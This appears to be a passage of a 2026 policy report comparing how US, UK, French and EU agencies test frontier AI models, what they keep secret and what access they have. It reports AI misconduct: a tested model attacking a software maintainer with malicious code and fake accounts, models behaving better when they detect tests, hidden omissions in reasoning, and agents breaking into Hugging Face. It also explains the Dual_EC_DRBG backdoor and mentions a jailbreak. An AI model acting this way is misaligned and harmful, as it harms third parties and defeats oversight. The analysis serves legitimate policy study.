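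This is close to what Cohen and colleagues would expect, since an alarming event gave the White House a reason to take control of an existing agency. But about six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had himself invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre, which makes the change look less like a simple seizure of power. Lutnick may have wanted their support, or he may have expected the White House to take over anyway.

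The agency that formally owned a risk did not always make the decisions about it. Commerce imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, after CAISI had apparently tested one of them. But Transformer describes the decision as resulting from a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, the adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick seems to have had less influence than some of them, and CAISI's results had little influence.

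The think tank CNAS (2026) calls the three agencies that lead on the June framework a "three-headed hydra". It expects continuing friction but thinks the structure reflects how many areas AI affects. Moe would probably see the structure as a political compromise. According to Cuéllar, Moe's later work treated ineffective agencies as an almost inevitable result of such reorganisations. The NSA's threshold and Commerce's reviews could still work well together, but neither agency can direct the other if they disagree about a model.

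### What would change at Commerce?

Commerce's mission is to create conditions for economic growth, and some members of Congress worry that this conflicts with CAISI's work on safety. They have discussed moving the centre to the energy, defence or state department. Others want to increase its funding, which was about $15 million in 2026. One draft bill would authorise $100 million, but a House spending ceiling limited a more modest bill to $20 million, Transformer reports.

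In Ting's model, a protected budget stops Commerce from spending safety money on growth. Money beyond that helps only if the people in charge want to use it for safety. CAISI's staff may well want to, but Ting treats an agency as a single decision-maker, and in practice a commerce secretary or a White House official can overrule the staff.

Moving the centre could put it under people who care more about safety, but they might care about only one part of it. A defence department could value tests for hacking at 1 and tests for misalignment at 0.2. Most of the money would then go to tests for hacking, and misalignment would be in the same position as safety in the example.

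## How does the owner affect what is kept secret?

Moving the Commerce centre to another department would also affect how much outsiders learn about its work. A defence ministry has stronger legal grounds for keeping a test result secret than a measurement agency, and its staff are more used to doing so. But any agency can decide not to publish something, as seems to have happened to the centre's own reports in June 2026, while it was still part of Commerce.

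### Routes to secrecy

Classification is the strictest method. In the United States, an authorised official decides that releasing certain information could damage national security, chooses a level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and marks the document. Only people who have a security clearance and need the information may read it. Anyone who reuses the information must carry over the marking, so if a Commerce scientist quotes a classified NSA test result, that part of the report becomes classified too. Under rules President Obama set in 2009, the defence secretary can classify information up to Top Secret and the commerce secretary up to Secret. Labour and consumer-protection agencies rarely need to classify anything.

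Under freedom-of-information laws, an agency must release a requested record unless an exemption applies. In the United States, a requester who is refused can sue, and the agency then usually has to produce a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. Every agency can use the exemptions for trade secrets and internal advice, but intelligence agencies have extra protection. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold even unclassified information about its activities, and Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not cover GCHQ. The Act does cover the Cabinet Office, which includes AISI.

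The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the president's closest advisers, so a risk could become harder to investigate if they took it over. The act does cover other White House offices, including the National Cyber Director's, which explained how it handles requests in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026).

Any agency that needs something from a company can sign a confidentiality agreement. A developer may let a government test an unreleased model only if the testers promise not to reveal certain details. If testing is voluntary, the developer can refuse access to an agency that wants to publish too much.

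An agency needs no legal power to leave a report unpublished. Its head, or someone more senior, just decides to keep it internal. Nobody has to give a reason or set an end date, and the public may never learn that the report exists.

### The missing announcement and the paused reports

The Commerce centre was already doing some of its work in secret before the White House intervened. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement that later disappeared, said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but did not name those models or give any results. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified environments.

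The announcement came out on 5 May. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that by the afternoon of 11 May the announcement's web address led to an error message, and later to the centre's general website. Reuters checked this itself, so the deletion is in little doubt, but the claim that the White House was involved depends on Gold's anonymous sources.

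The evidence for the June instruction also comes from anonymous sources. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the new executive order. The centre would keep testing models internally, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came as concern grew that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

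Three weeks later Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for publication to resume. He addressed his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios at the White House, although the centre belonged to Commerce. In the letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that published findings help researchers and companies build better tests. He also praised the public reports in which the centre had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Budd relied on press reports about the instruction, so his letter does not independently confirm it.

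Despite the pause, the centre and AISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a Chinese model, on 23 July. It compared Kimi K3 with other models on a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test it had developed with the centre, by then called CAISSI. DualChem has 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose. Scale disclosed these findings but withheld the test data.

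The latest change came on 24 November, when CAISSI asked for public comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much a model helps its user. Two weeks earlier, ABC News had published an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is no longer entirely true, because the centre again publishes on methods, but there is no sign that it has resumed regular reports on American companies' models.

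### The classified test and the unpublished framework

President Trump's June order classifies the cyber benchmark from the start. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and Budd read the order as leaving that decision to the director of the NSA. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, says companies may assess their own models against the benchmark. A large developer could do this with staff who have security clearances, but a start-up without such staff might learn only that its model had passed the threshold, not why.

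The order did not require the government to classify or publish the voluntary framework for sharing models. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final but did not disclose its text or testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). People familiar with the plans told Semafor that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing the next day (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Axios reported, citing three anonymous sources, that only participating companies would get to see the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

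Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The White House science office soon produced 132 pages, with nearly all of the text redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

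Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office replied for itself, the science office, the Treasury and Commerce's export-control bureau. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the government's letter and Vaughn index:

- **The framework** is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cites classification, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection of internal advice.
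- **A draft executive order** from 24 May, also seven pages long, contains discussion of legal authority. The government withheld it as internal advice.
- **Messages to AI companies**, 28 of them, identify the "trusted partners" that may use a model early. The government cites classification, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality, because the names come from companies' customer lists.

The first message about partners in the index is dated 25 June, so officials were clearing companies for early access more than a month before they finished the framework. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The case for classifying the whole framework is harder to judge. Officials discussed it with staff from several companies, including Nvidia, in August. That would be unusual for a fully classified document unless everyone present had a clearance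 or the officials left out the sensitive parts.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. Such cases can take a long time, and the government's overall backlog of information requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

### What Britain, France and the EU disclose

AISI publishes more than its American counterpart, including some things that reflect badly on its own work. For example, it reported an incident from July 2026, when it was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted.

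In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an inquiry in which its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour might not carry over to real work. Because AISI published the inquiry, other laboratories can use these findings to check their own test environments.

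AISI still withholds a lot. In early 2024 it said it would keep its detailed evaluation methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and would publish selected results without commercially sensitive or security-related information. That May it reported results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers could see what leading models could do but not which company had made them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 similarly focuses on how abilities change over time. The British government also hasn't published any danger thresholds for biological or chemical weapons.

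France's INESIA presents its research themes publicly, and its member organisations publish scientific work, but it does not appear to issue regular reports on named frontier models. Its two sponsors could push it towards more secrecy or more openness. The SGDSN, the prime minister's security office, writes the government's rules on protecting classified information, while the economy ministry has more reason to want guidance that companies can read.

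The EU's AI Office keeps most results confidential, but anyone can read the code of practice and see which risks a developer has to assess. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the office detailed reports on their models, and publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and security interests, so outsiders will not normally see the full reports. However, the Commission must publish a list of the models that carry systemic risk, roughly equivalent to a public list of America's covered frontier models.

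| Body or system | Standard | Tests | Results | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber framework | Threshold classified, framework withheld | Classified | None public | November 2026 |
| CAISSI | Draft guidance public | Some methods public; DualChem's data held back | Kimi K3 assessment public; reports on American models paused | November 2026 |
| AISI | No public danger thresholds | Some tools public; sensitive methods withheld | Trends, selected results and an incident inquiry | October 2026 |
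| INESIA | No public danger thresholds | Research themes public | No regular reports on named models | December 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Code of practice public | Developers do much of the testing | Full reports confidential; some summaries from developers | August 2026 |

### When is secrecy justified?

Secrecy is easiest to justify for test questions. If developers train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, its score no longer shows what it can do. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company withheld DualChem's data for this reason.

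Detailed results can also help attackers. If a report showed that one model was unusually good at breaking into hospital networks, criminals would know which model to use. An account of how testers got round its safeguards would help them even more. Some tests also require classified knowledge. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Gold that only the government can properly measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Testers would need to know the secrets to check the model's answers.

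These arguments support withholding test questions, methods of attack and some scores. They provide much less reason to hide which kinds of model the government reviews, how long a review takes or how a company can appeal, and an agency can publish those details without revealing the test questions. The government may have a better argument for withholding its framework that it cannot make openly, but it has withheld all seven pages, including any that only describe the procedure.

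Secrecy puts some developers at a disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left developers of open-source models out of the August preview, so the largest companies know rules that their smaller rivals may have to guess. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which the government approves the Republican Party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one. There is no evidence that this happened, but the public couldn't tell if it had, because the partner list is secret.

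Allies face a similar problem. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework has evidently not stopped all sharing, because AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September.

Errors are the other big concern. A benchmark can be too easy, contain wrong answers or miss an important kind of attack, and people outside the agency often notice what its staff overlook. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting such important judgements on faith in the institution alone. Reviewers with security clearances can catch some mistakes, but these reviewers are fewer and may share the same assumptions.

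### NIST, the NSA and a random-number generator

The United States has divided a technical job between NIST and the NSA before. In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a large role in protecting civilian government computers. Congress objected, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 made NIST responsible for security standards on unclassified federal systems, with technical help from the NSA. The NSA kept responsibility for classified systems.

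The NSA wanted these standards to keep American systems secure, but it also wanted to read foreign communications, and foreigners often bought products that followed American standards.

In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers, which computers need in order to make encryption keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The standard gave two points, *P* and *Q*. The generator holds a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

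1. It calculates *sP* and takes the horizontal coordinate as its new secret number, *t*.
2. It calculates *tQ* and outputs the horizontal coordinate without its first 16 bits.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P = dQ*. This person sees one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and gets a list of candidates for *tQ*. Multiplying the right candidate by *d* gives *d(tQ) = t(dQ) = tP*. The horizontal coordinate of *tP* is the generator's next secret number, so the person can predict everything that follows, including encryption keys. They can find the right candidate by checking the predictions against a little more output.

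Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They showed that such a number might exist and would let its owner break the generator, but they could not show that anyone had it. NIST kept the method in its standard for six more years.

In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had a secret programme to influence encryption standards. NIST quickly advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and removed the method from its draft standard in 2014. The journalist Joseph Menn reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Most cryptographers believe the NSA planted a back door, but the agency has never publicly confirmed that it held the secret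 number.

Someone else later exploited the same design. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that intruders had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's version of *Q* with a different one, which would have let them read protected traffic.

NIST formally owned the standard, but it depended on the NSA's expertise and did not insist on knowing where the points came from. An outside review in 2014 advised NIST to hire more cryptographers and to be ready to reject the NSA's advice. CAISSI is in a similarly weak position. In August 2026, Gold put its staff at roughly 30, and the June order only requires the lead agencies to consult Commerce on the benchmark. If the NSA made an error in the test, CAISSI might lack the people or the access to find it.

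Some of the NSA's secret advice was good. In the 1970s it helped change parts of an earlier encryption standard, DES, without explaining why, and many people suspected sabotage. Around 1990, academics worked out that the changes had protected DES against a form of attack that was not publicly known in the 1970s. But the NSA had also favoured a short key, which later made DES too easy to break. For well over a decade, outsiders could not tell the helpful advice from the harmful.

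Dual_EC_DRBG was public because companies had to be able to build it into their products, so two researchers with no clearance could find the problem within about a year. Nobody outside the government can examine a classified AI benchmark that way. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA has an interest both in defending American networks and in breaking into foreign ones. This doesn't mean the agency would rig the benchmark, but it is a good reason to let somebody else check it.

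### Did the owner or the White House cause the change?

The pause in the centre's model reports came mainly from the White House, if press accounts are right. The centre was part of the Commerce Department both before and after June, and it had no new legal duty of secrecy. It published again when the subject was a Chinese model or a testing method. Commerce's own habits had not stopped the centre from publishing, but Commerce did not protect its ability to publish either.

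Being near the head of government doesn't have to make a testing body secretive. AISI moved into the Cabinet Office in July, much closer to the prime minister, and three months later it published an inquiry into its own failed test. It might not have been as open under a prime minister who wanted it to keep quiet.

Ownership matters more for the cyber benchmark. The president ordered the secrecy, but choosing the NSA as the owner made the secrecy much easier to carry out and will make it harder to undo. The framework is a mixed case, because the bodies withholding records about it include the Treasury and part of Commerce, neither of which is an intelligence agency.

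The two kinds of secrecy would also end differently. If the White House lifted the pause tomorrow, CAISSI could start publishing its reports within days, except for details that its agreements with developers protect. The NSA's results would first have to be declassified, and even then the 1959 law would let the agency withhold them.

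## How does the owner affect who may test the models?

In the United States and Britain, no law requires developers to let the government test a model before release, so an agency's access there depends on whether it has companies' trust, something to offer them and the staff to run the tests. The EU's AI Office can demand access by law, but as of 6 December 2026 there was no public sign that it had tested a model this way.

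### Levels of access

Access can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a desk in the developer's office.

Anyone with an account can test a model through its public interface. This shows what a criminal with the same account could get out of it, including by trickery. But if the model won't explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the information or is withholding it. The tester can also set a long task and watch whether the model cheats. But a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual, and the tester can't see why it acted as it did.

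A version without safeguards helps testers tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or is refusing to share it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and add filters that block some questions and answers. With these protections removed, testers can measure the most that the model could contribute to an attack, which matters because users often find ways around safeguards. This version is less useful for studying misalignment, because removing safeguards can change how a model behaves in general. For example, it might lie about its work even if the version that customers use does not.

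Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers usually hide this text from customers or show only a summary. A tester who can read all of it might find that the model had detected the test, or had detected that a file was missing and deliberately left this out of its answer. Reading the reasoning may be the easiest way to look for misalignment, but it does not always match the process that produced the answer. In tests for misuse, the reasoning can show how close a model came to helping with a harmful request before it refused.

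A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. A tester who has them can study the model's internal activity, weaken the signals that go with recognising a test, and see whether its behaviour changes. The tester can also retrain the model to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. An agency with the weights can run the model on its own closed network, where the developer cannot see the questions. However, each extra copy is another that a spy could steal.

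Testers who work inside an AI company can examine more than the finished model, including earlier versions, incident logs, and how managers responded to staff concerns. They can also check how well the company spots users who are trying to build weapons. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so an agency that waited for a finished model would have started testing after the break-in. No American law yet places government evaluators inside AI companies, although members of Congress have proposed it.

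An agency looking for misalignment needs deeper access to a model than one that only wants to measure the model's skill at hacking or biology. A version without safeguards is often enough to measure those skills.

### Access by agreement

The American testing centre in the Commerce Department relies on agreements with AI companies. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The agreements are quick to set up because they don't require a new law, but a new government can change what they cover and a company can stop cooperating.

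President Trump's order of June 2026 created a separate route to access, the voluntary window of up to 30 days. The White House made this access subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and "insider-risk", the danger that a government employee leaks or misuses the model. The order does not define "access", so a developer could offer the model's weights or only an account on its own servers.

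Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that a company that declines the programme can still have its model labelled a covered frontier model, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). He is right about models already on sale, because the NSA can test those like any other customer, but it cannot test an unreleased model that the developer keeps to itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects some pressure to take part anyway, because voluntary schemes tend to become the expected standard once most of an industry joins.

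The pressure may already be stronger than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He doesn't name the models or his sources, and some of these cases may already be public, such as the June export controls on Anthropic's models. If he is right, a company takes a real risk by refusing access, even though access is officially voluntary.

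Britain's AISI also depends on companies' consent. It has no equivalent of the 30-day window and no official who can label a model, but it regularly gets models before their release. In return, developers get free expert testing from a body that cannot fine them.

### The EU's powers and their use so far

The European Commission's AI Office can test a model without the developer's consent. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* how the office's powers under the AI Act build on one another. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if its panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access through an interface or other technical means, which can include source code.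 Afterwards, the office can require the measures covered by Article 93. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses to provide information or access. The Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 does not mention weights or internal reasoning, although "other technical means" might cover both. The Act also gives the office no general right to approve a model before release.

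All of these powers have been in force since 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that carry systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

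The incidents with AI agents were a harder case for the office. In September a Commission spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered some documents about the incidents, but that the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

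In November the Commission asked the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

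The office has requested information under Article 91 several times, but there is no known evaluation under Article 92. An open letter that Uuk describes urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, which suggests that none had begun by late November. The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases the dialogues do not settle.

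The EU AI Office faces two obstacles to going further. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Act covers models that companies put on the EU market, and some of these incidents involved systems still in testing. The office is also short of testers. Christoph describes the unit for the most capable models as small, and cites the organisation Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

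| Tester | Basis for access | Can it insist? | Known use | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US Commerce Department) | Agreements with developers | No | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | November 2026 |
| NSA | Voluntary framework under the June order | Not under the order | No official account; VandeHei reports close scrutiny of unreleased models | December 2026 |
| AISI | Voluntary arrangements | No | Regular tests before release, including GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 |
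| EU AI Office | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Yes, for models on the EU market | Requests for information; no known evaluation | December 2026 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Registration rules for public AI services | Yes, before launch | Checks on political and other content | September 2025 |

AISI has no legal right of access, but it is better known for testing misalignment than the two bodies in the table that can insist on access. China's regulator checks what a chatbot will say, and the AI Office has so far reviewed documents. AISI has published much more than either about how frontier models behave.

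### A spy agency or a civilian one?

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August that his agency wanted access to "all the models". DiMolfetta notes that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it for security. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

The NSA's strongest argument is its expertise. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models. He gives encryption as an example. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Few people outside the NSA could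 have judged how serious the news was.

But some of the officials and experts Gold interviewed thought the Commerce centre was the only agency properly staffed for testing. Both views could be right, because they concern different tests. A codebreaking expert may never have designed an experiment to find out whether a model hides its mistakes.

Security clearances are essential for tests that involve secrets, but American clearances are normally open only to citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. A cleared tester may also not be allowed to explain a problem to the engineer who has to fix it. Testing whether a model lies about having finished a task usually requires no secrets, so requiring clearances for misalignment tests like this one creates most of these problems with few of the benefits.

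Companies may be more open with a civilian agency. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's cyber expertise, but described the Commerce centre's experts as a trusted resource for developers and wanted the two to work together. The encryption episode suggests that American companies will talk to the NSA when they see a good reason, but foreign companies may not. Ropes & Gray warns that giving a model to an American signals-intelligence agency could raise sovereignty and security concerns in a developer's home country. The French government, for example, would probably be unhappy if Mistral, the leading French developer, handed the NSA an unreleased model.

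Customers abroad have a similar worry. A German bank might wonder whether the NSA had used its early access to learn how to manipulate the model the bank's staff now use. There is no evidence that the NSA has done this, but the bank has no way to check.

The NSA also wants to use these models. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos, both to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The article also reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to speed up analysts' work.

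This gives the NSA mixed motives as a tester. If it found that a new model could break into a type of router common in both Ohio and Shanghai, warning the manufacturer would protect Americans but also close a way into Chinese networks. The NSA might also be reluctant to recommend weakening a capability its own operators want.

The NSA could test more strictly for misalignment because it uses the models itself. If an AI agent ignored its instructions inside a classified network, the NSA would have to deal with the consequences, so it has good reason to check for this behavior beforehand. A civilian agency that never uses the models for anything important has less at stake.

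Owning the tests does not guarantee the NSA access either. DiMolfetta reports that parts of the agency temporarily lost the use of Mythos 5 during the dispute over export controls. Commerce had imposed those controls to contain the model, but they also interrupted another department's work with it.

### Money, staff and results

Published figures for the Commerce centre's budget differ because not all of them include a loan from a government technology fund. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and ABC News uses this figure. Transformer adds the $10 million loan, spread over two years, for an annual total of about $15 million.

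The comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. ABC News puts AISI's budget at about eight times the centre's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. With centre budgets of $10 million and $15 million respectively, those ratios imply about $80 million and almost $90 million for AISI, so the two sources roughly agree about its budget. Gold gives the American centre roughly 30 staff and AISI three times as many, or around 90.

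Congress may narrow the gap a little. The bill that a House committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, about a quarter of AISI's current budget, and cap the number of technical experts the centre could hire. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the money "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the cap, but withdrew both, according to Roll Call. The NSA, by contrast, has tens of thousands of people working at its headquarters, although it has not published how many test AI models.

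Budgets show how much testing an institute can afford, while system cards give one measure of what that testing finds. In these documents, developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Transformer compared OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. Both companies' cards listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that the American centre had found.

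On this count, AISI's findings appeared in both cards and the centre's in neither. That is a very small sample. Developers also write the cards, so a missing finding doesn't prove the centre found nothing. It may have reported a flaw privately, or the flaw may have been classified.

The centre has identified serious problems before. In 2025 OpenAI credited it with finding two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of computers the agent was using. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and published the results.

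The type of owner is a poor explanation for the gap in 2026. When the two companies published those cards, AISI was still in Britain's innovation department and its counterpart was in the Commerce Department, which has a similar mission. It seems more important that AISI had more money and more people, and that no one had told it to step back.

### Who is left out?

Labour ministries have no place in any of these testing arrangements, but this probably matters less than it seems. A ministry can find out whether a model can do a bookkeeper's work with only the public version and some bookkeepers to mark the answers. Early access would give it a few weeks' head start on a change that takes companies months or years to make. The ministry would gain more from developers' records of how people use the models, which a testing agreement does not normally provide.

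Consumer agencies can also test as customers, for instance by posing as a lonely 13-year-old with a companion chatbot. The FTC can also legally compel companies to answer questions about their products. In that respect it has more power over an American developer than CAISI has, or than the June order gives the NSA. But it has no way to see a model before the public does.

Academics mostly have to work through the public interface, where a researcher who asks for help with a pathogen may be mistaken for a criminal and lose their account. The EU offers a few of them a better route. Its Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, and an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, advises the AI Office on model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel's experts can warn the office about a systemic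 risk, and the office can appoint them to evaluate a model.

In the United States, private companies do some of this work. Scale AI's DualChem, for example, is meant to help government agencies assess the chemical risks of models, FedScoop reports. Scale has the skills and can hire faster than a government department. But Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025, so Scale may test a part-owner's models.

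The White House also excluded open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the American programme's voluntary tests, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). These models are the easiest to study after release, and the Commerce centre examined DeepSeek's without needing an agreement, but the programme gives the government no access to them before release. This gap is strange, because a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but can't take back downloaded copies of an open one.

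Transformer reports that Britain's institute gets early access to American models and has a memorandum with the Commerce centre on sharing research and tests. Most other allies have to wait for the public version or, within the EU, for the AI Office to use its powers. Even Britain's access depends on American companies and on American export rules, which in June kept parts of the NSA from accessing a model.

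## Does the owner change which remedies are pursued?

The Commerce Department could impose those export rules in June because it already ran a licensing system for sensitive exports. This fits a common view that agencies use the tools they already have, as do the FTC's deception cases and labour ministries' spending on retraining. But these examples are weak evidence that the choice of agency determines the remedy, because governments also tend to give a risk to an agency whose tools seem suitable.

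There are two better ways to test the idea. If an agency uses a familiar tool on a problem the tool wasn't designed for, convenience is probably part of the reason. If the same staff move to a new department and their remedies change, the new owner may be the cause, but only if the budget, the leaders and the law stayed roughly the same, which they rarely do.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

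In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in hacking. Researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the problem first to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic did not comply. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

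The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreign employees at its American offices. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone, including Americans.

Commerce had to stretch its powers to do this. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that could reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never treated a model itself as a controlled item. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting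 a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

The evidence for the order is disputed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence, though it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to The Decoder, Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

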